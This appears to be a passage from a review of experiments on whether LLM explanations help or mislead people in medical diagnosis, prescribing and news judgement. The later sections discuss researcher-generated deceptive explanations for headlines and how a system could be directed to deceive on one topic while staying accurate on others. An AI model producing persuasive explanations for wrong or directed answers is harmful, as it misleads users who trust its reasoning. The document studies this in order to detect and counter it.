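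Editing a step also differs from dragging a bar in EluciDebug because the model still reads the original application, including the postcode. If a loan officer deletes a sentence about the applicant's short time in her job and the advice changes, the officer has learned that the sentence mattered. If the advice stays the same, the officer can't tell whether the sentence was irrelevant or the model reached the same refusal another way.

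Changing the model itself takes many examples and access to its parameters. Karvonen and colleagues measured the results of their prompt edits and trained models on them, so that each model learned to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. Training made these predictions much better, including on prompts from a source the models hadn't trained on. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Even the successful training improved only what the models could say about their mistakes, because it wasn't meant to prevent them.

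A user who corrects a language model also sees very little of what the correction does. A loan officer who edits a reasoning step, for example, sees only one new answer about one applicant. In EluciDebug, by contrast, arrows appeared after every edit to mark each prediction that had become more or less certain, a grey background marked the messages that had changed folders, and users could undo the edit if it had done harm.

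## Diagnoses explained to radiologists, family doctors and lay people

A doctor consults an AI system to reach the right diagnosis, not to predict or repair the system. Two experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether the system's explanations help. In one, radiologists diagnosed more accurately when GPT-4 explained itself step by step. In the other, a language model's explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong predictions, and helped family doctors less than a prediction alone did.

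### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group worked unaided, and the other three each saw the output of an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in a different format.

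One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The *standard output*, GPT-4's reply to a plain request for a diagnosis, was three sentences long and suggested a cancer that had spread, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The *ranked list* gave five possible diagnoses with a comment on each. It put "metastatic carcinoma" first and didn't mention melanoma. The *step-by-step* output named melanoma and went through her symptoms, scans and history.

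| Format | Average length in words | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 63 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 209 | 65% (first item), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 189 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The step-by-step group also beat the standard group by 7.2 points, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be close to zero. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists.

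### Did the reasons help radiologists catch errors?

When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 80.0 per cent of cases with the ranked list, 30.6 per cent with the standard output and 30.4 per cent with step-by-step reasons. Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but these figures support that only in comparison with the ranked list, since radiologists given the standard output adopted wrong diagnoses about as often.

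The published percentages and group sizes fit only one set of counts for these last two groups, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| | Standard output | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which GPT-4 was right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 320 of 360 times (89%) | 340 of 368 times (92%) |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 34 of 120 times (28%) | 28 of 92 times (30%) |
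| Correct answers that came from following GPT-4, as a share of all answers | 67% | 74% |

The two shares in the last row differ by 7.2 points, which is the step-by-step group's entire advantage. So radiologists in the two groups were about equally likely to give a correct answer against GPT-4's advice. The step-by-step group did better because it received one more correct diagnosis and followed correct diagnoses slightly more often.

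The extra right diagnosis accounts for about 4.6 of the 7.2 points, and a difference of one case in 20 could easily be luck. If the prompt did improve GPT-4's accuracy, a hospital could get that benefit by using the prompt and showing doctors only the conclusion.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasons, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the standard output, compared with 77.6 per cent unaided. The researchers object that this leaves out the cases where GPT-4's support made the most difference. It does, but in those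 cases the quality of the advice varied along with its format, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of the format.

Flaws in the explanations also had little effect. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 90.8 per cent of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0 per cent of the time when it was faulty. The two figures come from different patients, and a radiologist may recognise a correct diagnosis despite bad reasons for it. Still, if radiologists had relied on the steps to check the diagnosis, faulty steps should have made them less likely to follow it.

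The steps also may not show how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis in the first sentence and the reasons afterwards, so the reasons are an after-the-fact explanation, although the researchers call the format "chain of thought".

The result for the ranked list is harder to explain. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. But in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so this can't be the whole explanation. The wrong first items may also have been more tempting. "Metastatic carcinoma", for example, is nearly right for a patient whose melanoma has spread, but the researchers counted only fully correct answers.

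### Lay people and photographs of moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Participants first learned a standard checklist that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. Each then judged 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI system that was wrong about two of them.

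One group saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. The others saw the prediction with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with reasons in plain language. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason to a lay person, so its text justified another system's answer. They also told it to be brief and to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues say may have made it sound more confident.

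| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are in percentage points and come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the two largest effects as about 13 and 21 per cent.

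The formats that most improved participants' accuracy when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong. Participants chose between only two answers, so both effects mean that more of them agreed with the AI. If the reasons had helped people understand the photographs, they should have improved accuracy when the AI was right without making its wrong predictions more harmful.

In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that its two halves did not match. Harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, so a participant could see some asymmetry in the photograph and mistakenly feel that she had checked the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited features that were absent, and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

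The quality of the text seems to have mattered little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. Among low-rated explanations of correct predictions, the language model's text still improved participants' accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps and 9.2 points more than similar photographs. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the published article, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. (Experiments with prescriptions and news headlines help explain why wrong explanations persuade.)

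### How accurate the AI has to be

The language model's reasons gave lay people the highest average accuracy, so a developer might conclude that every prediction should come with them. Whether that is right depends on how often the AI is correct. If *p* is the proportion of correct predictions, the average change in accuracy is

with reasons: 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

with the prediction alone: 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*).

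Reasons add 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtract 6.5 points when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, adding reasons helps on balance when 4.8*p* is greater than 6.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58 per cent. Compared with no AI at all, predictions with reasons begin to help at about 61 per cent, and predictions alone at about 63 per cent.

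An explanation that helped readers recognise errors could be better than a prediction alone at any level of accuracy. These explanations had a break-even point because they increased agreement with both right and wrong predictions. A badge reading "approved by experts" would have the same break-even point if it increased agreement by the same amounts, so the higher average isn't evidence of understanding.

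The 58 per cent figure is rough because it assumes that the effects stay constant, whereas people who often saw the AI fail would probably follow it less. The extra harm from reasons was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but someone who wrongly dismisses a melanoma may lose much more than someone who has an unnecessary check-up. If the harm from following a wrong prediction were five times the benefit of following a right one, the AI would have to be right 87 per cent of the time (32.5 ÷ 37.3) for the explanations to break even. The AI in the experiment was right 83 per cent of the time, so the explanations would have done more harm than good.

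### Family doctors and skin disease

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians (family doctors) a harder task. The doctors saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. AI assistance raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with the language model's reasons, the smallest gain from any of the four kinds of assistance. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so it is weak evidence that the reasons hindered the doctors.

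When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed in any format. The researchers conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them. They think doctors check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence for it. Doctors who were right 11.5 per cent of the time had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be wrong both times, so she would appear to have resisted the advice. Lay people started at about 70 per cent and had only two options, so their deference was easy to detect.

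The doctors also rejected much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right about nearly 80 per cent of the photographs, but with its help the doctors' first diagnosis was right only about 33 per cent of the time. They therefore put the AI's correct diagnosis first in at most about 42 per cent of the cases where it offered one. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may just be underreliance on it.

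A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. But this measure also counts people who couldn't diagnose the difficult photographs. The AI made two or three errors per participant, so a doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of being wrong in all of those cases and being counted as deferential. Some of the gap between students and doctors could therefore be due to diagnostic skill rather than willingness to follow the AI.

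The language model's reasons did seem to help the doctors judge how much to trust their own answers. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the reasons and 0.08 with no AI. The benefit persisted even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, so this could matter even if her diagnoses don't improve. But the reasons made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

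Specialists may get more from an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed melanoma with an AI system's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average accuracy, which gave equal weight to detecting melanomas and to recognising harmless moles, rose from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations. The gain was small and uneven. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

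### Chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

The skin experiment can't show whether doctors are immune to persuasive text, because their accuracy had so little room to fall. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a task that was more likely to reveal deference. It tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. An AI system suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time.

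Each participant judged 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with an explanation in words and 20 with both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, so differences between the formats couldn't come from the quality of the advice. The researchers told participants, however, that these were four different AI systems.

The formats made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Medical training therefore didn't protect them from being swayed by text.

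Three expert radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can describe an X-ray fairly accurately and still support the wrong finding. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was rated highly, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when it gave no explanation. This is the problem with reasons that are equally convincing for right and wrong advice. Here, the text could be convincing partly because much of it was true.

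Explanations helped most when they were factually sound for right suggestions and factually poor for wrong ones. In those cases, text and a heat map together beat no explanation by 6.3 points and text alone by 7.1. Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the two to judge the advice. For example, a doctor who reads about a problem at the base of the left lung might become suspicious if the heat map highlights the right lung, a mismatch she couldn't notice from the text alone.

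Participants ranked text highest on average and heat maps lowest, although text was not the format that helped them most. They judged the system with heat maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, when the two were equally accurate. They spent about 43 seconds per image with text, compared with 36 seconds without an explanation. A hospital that asked its doctors which format they preferred would probably choose text, which led to the most overreliance.

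### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the two 2026 experiments comes from their different comparisons. The 12.2-point gain for radiologists is relative to no help, so it includes the value of GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its reasons. In the skin experiment, advice with the language model's reasons also produced gains over no help, of 7.7 points for lay people and 17.7 for family doctors. The results are mixed only when that advice is compared with advice that lacks those reasons.

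The radiology experiment is weak evidence on whether an explanation is better than none. Its standard output often included a short rationale, so radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were often just getting a longer explanation. Each format also came from a separate request to GPT-4, so the diagnosis sometimes differed between formats. The skin and X-ray experiments are better evidence about explanations because they kept the prediction the same and changed only what accompanied it. They give little support to the idea that text helps people catch errors.

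Skill at the task, rather than a medical degree, probably explains some of the remaining difference. On the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, radiologists working without help were right 77.6 per cent of the time, so they usually had a diagnosis of their own to compare with GPT-4's advice. Family doctors had far more medical knowledge than the lay participants but could seldom identify these diseases from a photograph. Someone in that position can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense but not whether it fits the patient.

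The task also affects how easily people can use an explanation. A step-by-step account of a scan refers to features that a radiologist can look for, and she can reject the diagnosis if they aren't there. An explanation of a mole diagnosis is harder to check because "irregular" is a matter of degree, and a reader who expects an irregular border may well see one. No experiment has varied expertise, task and format together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

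### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

A clinic can change when family doctors see the AI's advice, which is quicker than training them as dermatologists. Xu and colleagues asked half of their participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction. The other half saw the prediction from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate, among both lay people and doctors.

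The order did seem to affect how people reached their answers. Seeing the AI first increased the proportion of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, although this was not significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants. Among family doctors who read the language model's reasons, the increase was 19.0 points. The measure of deference is more reliable here than in the comparison with students, because random assignment should have made the two groups similar in skill.

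By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. The two findings are compatible if early advice, right or wrong, influences doctors more than later advice. Showing a prediction early would then involve the same trade-off as adding persuasive reasons to it, and would help only if the AI was accurate enough.

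Deciding first also helps by revealing when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a lay person is right about 70 per cent of moles, the AI is right about 83 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 63 moles in 100, and 92 per cent of those shared answers will be right. On the other 37, the AI will be right only about 68 per cent of the time, so those are the moles to show a dermatologist. Real errors are probably not independent, since a misleading photograph can fool both, which makes agreement less reassuring. If the person sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, some of the 37 disagreements will disappear, and she won't know which moles needed a second look.

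## Prescriptions and news headlines: how explanations of wrong answers persuade

When lay people judged photographs of moles, explanations from a language model made them more likely to agree with an AI system, whether it was right or wrong. A prescribing experiment with medical students found the same pattern. The researchers think this happens because language models produce equally good arguments for right and wrong answers, while readers take a good argument as a sign that the answer is right. Anyone who wants to mislead people could exploit this, and a separate experiment did so with news headlines.

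### Medical students and GPT-4o

For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 clinical-year students at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of them correct. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again, making 3,855 decisions in total. They earned more for accurate estimates, and their final estimates also determined a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

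GPT-4o had correctly answered 73.4 per cent of the 817 questions in the full question bank. The students had scored 61.7 per cent on ten similar questions, so most of them had something to gain from its advice. Each student saw one of four versions of the advice, chosen at random. The advice named either a single drug or the two most likely drugs with percentages, and came either alone or with a paragraph of medical reasoning.

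One patient was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70 per cent chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30 per cent. In its explanation, it went through his blood results, cited atorvastatin's proven benefits for patients like him, and argued for keeping fenofibrate in reserve.

The researchers measured accuracy as the number of points a student gave the correct drug.

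| What students saw | Points on the correct drug when GPT-4o was right | Points on the correct drug when GPT-4o was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug, no explanation | 89.0 | 10.4 |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6 | 7.3 |
| Two drugs with percentages, no explanation | 85.7 | 18.2 |
| Two drugs with percentages, with explanation | 91.7 | 11.6 |
| Both formats together, no explanation | 87.4 | 14.3 |
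| Both formats together, with explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |

Explanations therefore added 6.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. Because GPT-4o was usually right, the average gain was 3.3 points. If these effects stayed constant, explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than 44 per cent of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2).

The average combines cases where explanations helped with cases where they hurt. When a student's first choice was wrong and GPT-4o was right, the correct drug ended up with 88.4 points with an explanation and 74.6 without one. When the student's first choice was right and GPT-4o was wrong, the correct drug ended up with 21.3 points with an explanation and 35.7 without one. When both were right, the explanation made almost no difference. So explanations had the most effect when the student and GPT-4o disagreed, and they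 moved the student towards GPT-4o whichever of them was right.

The estimated harm, a fall of 4.9 points, may come from only four prescribing problems. The published totals exactly match 11 right and 4 wrong recommendations for every student, which suggests that everyone answered the same 15 questions. If so, a different four problems could have produced a larger or smaller fall.

### Why a good argument is weak evidence

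It is often sensible to treat a person's good explanation as evidence that they are right. Khanna and colleagues cite research in which hesitation and hedging in people's explanations helped listeners tell who was likely to be right. GPT-4o's fluent paragraphs may lack such clues. The model writes from the patient's details and the drug it recommends, without an answer key, and can describe either drug in confident medical language.

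Their model of the reader has two parts. The first is an assumption that explanations of right and wrong advice are equally good on average. The second is that readers nevertheless give the recommended drug extra weight when its explanation is convincing:

weight = e^(λ*q*),

where *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily the reader is swayed. If λ is 0, the weight is 1 and the explanation changes nothing. A larger λ makes the reader update as if the adviser were more accurate than it is.

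Suppose a student gives drug A 75 points, drug B 5 points and the other three drugs 20 points between them. A is correct, but GPT-4o recommends B. If B were correct, an adviser with 73 per cent accuracy would recommend it with a probability of 0.73. If another drug were correct, the adviser would make a mistake 27 per cent of the time. The model assumes that mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong drugs, so the chance of a mistaken recommendation for B is 0.27 ÷ 4 = 0.0675. Multiplying the student's points by these probabilities gives

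A: 75 × 0.0675 = 5.06

B: 5 × 0.73 = 3.65

the other three: 20 × 0.0675 = 1.35.

These add up to 10.06, so A now has a 50 per cent chance of being correct and B has a 36 per cent chance. The student should be less sure of A than before but still prescribe it.

Now let the student treat GPT-4o as 88.2 per cent accurate. The two probabilities become 0.882 and 0.118 ÷ 4 = 0.0295, and the results are

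A: 75 × 0.0295 = 2.21

B: 5 × 0.882 = 4.41

the other three: 20 × 0.0295 = 0.59.

B now has a 61 per cent chance and A 31 per cent, so the student switches to B, the wrong drug. In the model, the student has given the recommendation a weight of about 2.8.

Khanna and colleagues worked backwards from each decision to the accuracy the student would have had to assume for the change in points to be correct. These accuracies averaged 88.2 per cent when the advice was right and came with an explanation. The averages for the other conditions were lower, and applying each of them to the same student is more realistic.

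| Accuracy the student assumes | Condition in which students assumed it | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0% | None (GPT-4o's true accuracy) | 50% | 36% |
| 75.8% | Wrong advice, no explanation | 48% | 40% |
| 79.2% | Wrong advice, with explanation | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| 83.9% | Right advice, no explanation | 38% | 52% |
| 88.2% | Right advice, with explanation | 31% | 61% |

Most of the exaggeration was there without any explanation. When the advice was right, students who saw no explanation assumed an accuracy 10.9 points too high, and explanations added another 4.3 points. When the advice was wrong, explanations added about 3 points, which in this example is just enough to move the student from A to B, and only because the two were already close.

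Some of what Khanna and colleagues call overreliance may also have been reasonable. The instructions to students gave GPT-4o's accuracy only as above 70 per cent. A student who took this to mean 80 per cent would count as overrelying, although that figure was consistent with the instructions.

The assumption that the explanations were equally good is plausible, but the experiment didn't have experts rate them. Even though GPT-4o had no answer key, its explanations of wrong answers could have been worse, because a confusing case could lead to both a wrong answer and a vaguer explanation. The explanations in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment did vary in factual quality. Still, the similar increases in assumed accuracy suggest that GPT-4o's explanations of right and wrong advice were about equally persuasive.

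Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong. That comparison is misleading, because students who already favoured the recommended drug could not move much further towards it, and more of them already favoured it when the advice was right. The assumed accuracy, which takes the student's starting point into account, differed between right and wrong advice by 8 points without explanations and 9 with them. Explanations seem to have made all the advice more influential without much affecting students' ability to tell good advice from bad.

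The explanations also made students more certain of wrong answers. On a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (all points on one drug), certainty after wrong advice averaged 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one. In a hospital, this could matter as much as the choice of drug, because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague.

### Percentages as a warning

Khanna and colleagues expected percentages to protect students from bad explanations, because an answer given only a 70 per cent chance may clearly be wrong. Instead, explanations of wrong advice lowered students' results by 6.6 points when the advice included percentages and by 3.1 when it named a single drug. The researchers suggest that a student might be cautious about "70 per cent" alone, but that a convincing medical explanation removes the doubt.

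The evidence for this is weak. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 if the estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The percentages also seem to have helped. After wrong advice, students who saw percentages and an explanation gave the correct drug 11.6 points, slightly more than the 10.4 given by students who saw a single drug and no explanation.

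The format with percentages also named a second drug, which may sometimes have been correct when the first was wrong. An explanation could then do harm by arguing against the right answer, as GPT-4o's would have if fenofibrate had been the right drug for the heart patient. The researchers' model can't represent this, because it treats the two formats as carrying the same information.

### The estimates in dollars

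The effects on students come from a randomised experiment, but the paper's estimates of what explanations are worth to society are much less reliable. Khanna and colleagues multiply the gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per diagnostic error. For a policy of always giving explanations, they report a value of $1.82 billion a year. Their own formula gives a hundred times as much:

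0.033 × 500,000,000 × $11,000 = $181.5 billion.

Neither figure is a reliable measure of real-world effects. A student's 3.3-point shift towards the correct drug in an exam question does not mean that a hospital would make 3.3 per cent fewer errors.

The paper also ranks policies, and this ranking doesn't depend on the dollar values. On the paper's own numbers, giving every doctor explanations in every case produces the largest average gain, 3.3 points. The paper instead recommends that regulators allow selective explanations, and reports a gain of 4.7 points from giving them only to less competent doctors. But that is the gain among the less competent half. The other half would get no explanations and therefore no gain, so the average across all doctors would be about 2.4 points. Similarly, explaining only when the AI is confident gains 4.4 points in the 52 per cent of cases where explanations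 are given, or about 2.3 points overall.

A selective policy would do better only if it withheld explanations from people they harm on balance. Khanna and colleagues found one possible group, students with above-average first answers but below-average confidence. These students did 12.4 points worse with explanations when GPT-4o was wrong, and 0.7 points worse overall. The result is exploratory and comes from a small part of the sample. To use it, a hospital would need to know which of its doctors were both good and unsure of themselves.

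### Explanations written to deceive

Nobody intended GPT-4o's mistakes about drugs, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate deception in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 American adults to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw a reason.

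The researchers generated these reasons by giving GPT-3, a much older model, a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and having it complete the sentence. GPT-3 didn't need to intend to deceive, because the researchers had already chosen the conclusion. They generated several reasons for each headline, used software to pick the most relevant and least repetitive, and checked the results themselves. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

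One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation said that the organisation had announced no such event. The deceptive one said that it was launching a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

A wrong verdict persuaded people even without an explanation. In the researchers' regression, the verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the reported coefficients show that the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. As in the prescribing experiment, most of the influence came from the AI's answer, and the explanation added to it.

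Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty or emotional content made them more persuasive. A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the truth have little to revise when an honest explanation agrees with them. The larger change in ratings therefore doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments.

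How well people did on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind made no significant difference to how much deceptive explanations swayed them. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more strongly after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers suspect overconfidence was the reason, but participants rated their knowledge after the AI's feedback, so a detailed explanation could also have made them feel knowledgeable.

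### When the reason doesn't support the conclusion

The researchers classified an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, and as logically invalid otherwise. The bus tour explanation is logically invalid because Planned Parenthood could run such a tour without announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza".

Participants rated false headlines 0.35 lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Deceptive explanations raised ratings by about the same amount on average, so an invalid explanation may have been little more persuasive than a verdict alone. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

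Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn to recognise bad arguments. That would help against reasons like the bus tour, but a valid argument can still start from a false statement. If an explanation had said that Planned Parenthood published the event's programme on its website, the logic would have been fine, and the reader would have had to visit the website to check whether that was true.

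Fact-checking can fail too. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment. Its trivia part lists as true the statement that the black box in a plane is black. The "honest" explanation says that the box has corrosion-proof paint "commonly known as matte black", and the "deceptive" one correctly says that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. The error remained even though each author had checked the facts independently, but it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

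### Telling a mistake from a deception

Danry and colleagues define a deceptive explanation as one that gives reasons to believe a false claim or disbelieve a true one. This covers a system's honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception, and a reader may see the same words in either case. A student can reject GPT-4o's advice because a blood value is wrong or because the reasoning doesn't support the recommended drug. The same checks work on a deceptive headline, but they don't show why the explanation is wrong.

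Mistakes and deliberate deception are harder to tell apart when every statement is true. GPT-4o might leave out a fact that counts against a drug because it overlooked it, while a system following a manufacturer's instructions might leave it out on purpose. Checking the statements won't reveal the omission, just as it wouldn't reveal the commission the fund adviser kept quiet about, but an explanation that argues for both sides might.

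Intent is easier to detect across many answers than in one. If someone is directing a system's answers, its mistakes will tend to favour them, whereas honest mistakes are likely to fall on difficult cases or on gaps in the system's training. Repeated testing can reveal that pattern, as it did with the sponsored flights.

A good record also protects users less against deception than against ordinary error. If GPT-4o has been right about 73 per cent of similar prescriptions, then 73 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will be right about the next one. But someone can direct a system to mislead users about one product or political claim and to be accurate about everything else. Users who tested it on other subjects would find it trustworthy, and its accurate explanations would make the false one more believable.

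### Reasons with nothing in them

Long before language models, psychologists asked whether a reason needs content to persuade people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach people at a photocopier and ask to go first. Sometimes the experimenter gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, which is true of anyone using a photocopier. When the experimenter had only a few pages to copy, people agreed more often if given this reason than if given none, but it didn't help when there were many pages.

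Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). With a prototype that recommended food, they found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of reported trust to real ones. This doesn't show that people would have followed bad recommendations.

The photocopier experiment's result for large requests suggests that people are more attentive when agreeing would inconvenience them, although writers often cite the experiment as proof that any reason will do. The headline experiment is also evidence against that claim, since people responded to whether the reason supported the conclusion.

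However, paying attention only partly protects readers. The medical students had money at stake and knew enough to follow the reasoning, but GPT-4o's explanations were full of relevant facts. Careful reading helps people notice when an explanation gives no real reason, but it helps much less against a good argument for the wrong drug, because they find relevant facts and take them as confirmation.

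### Who feels responsible for the decision

People may also check less because they feel the decision belongs to the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people each judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI system. About half also saw a chart of how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

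On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times, so the advice left them with slightly fewer correct answers. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how much of the responsibility for the outcome was the AI's rather than their own.

Participants who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible (a correlation of 0.63), and those who held it more responsible had more often given up correct answers (0.32). Matschak and colleagues propose that an explanation makes an AI system look like a decision-maker with reasons of its own, so the user feels less need to justify the decision and examines it less carefully.

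This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The charts did make the AI seem more transparent, and random assignment makes that result fairly secure. The later steps rely on ratings that participants gave after finishing the task, when someone who had followed the AI's bad advice might blame it for the result. Seeing the charts correlated only weakly with holding the AI responsible (0.10) and with giving up correct answers (0.11). With 200 people, correlations that small could easily be due to chance. Once the researchers accounted for trust and responsibility, transparency also went with fewer harmful changes of mind, so understanding the AI may help people who still regard the decision as theirs.

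If the proposed shift is real, it weakens Baum and colleagues' argument that reasons help a person take responsibility for a decision. Seeing the system's reasons might instead make Herbert, the hiring manager in their example, feel that the system made the decision.

Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the experiments on prescriptions, headlines and cars already recorded their own answers first, and some in all three still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Recording an answer first may have made these switches less common, but none of the experiments had a comparison group that saw the AI's advice without answering first.

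## Exam problems the reader cannot solve: reasoning traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice works only for people who have an answer. Many people consult a language model because they don't have one, so they have to judge the model's answer by whatever explanation comes with it.

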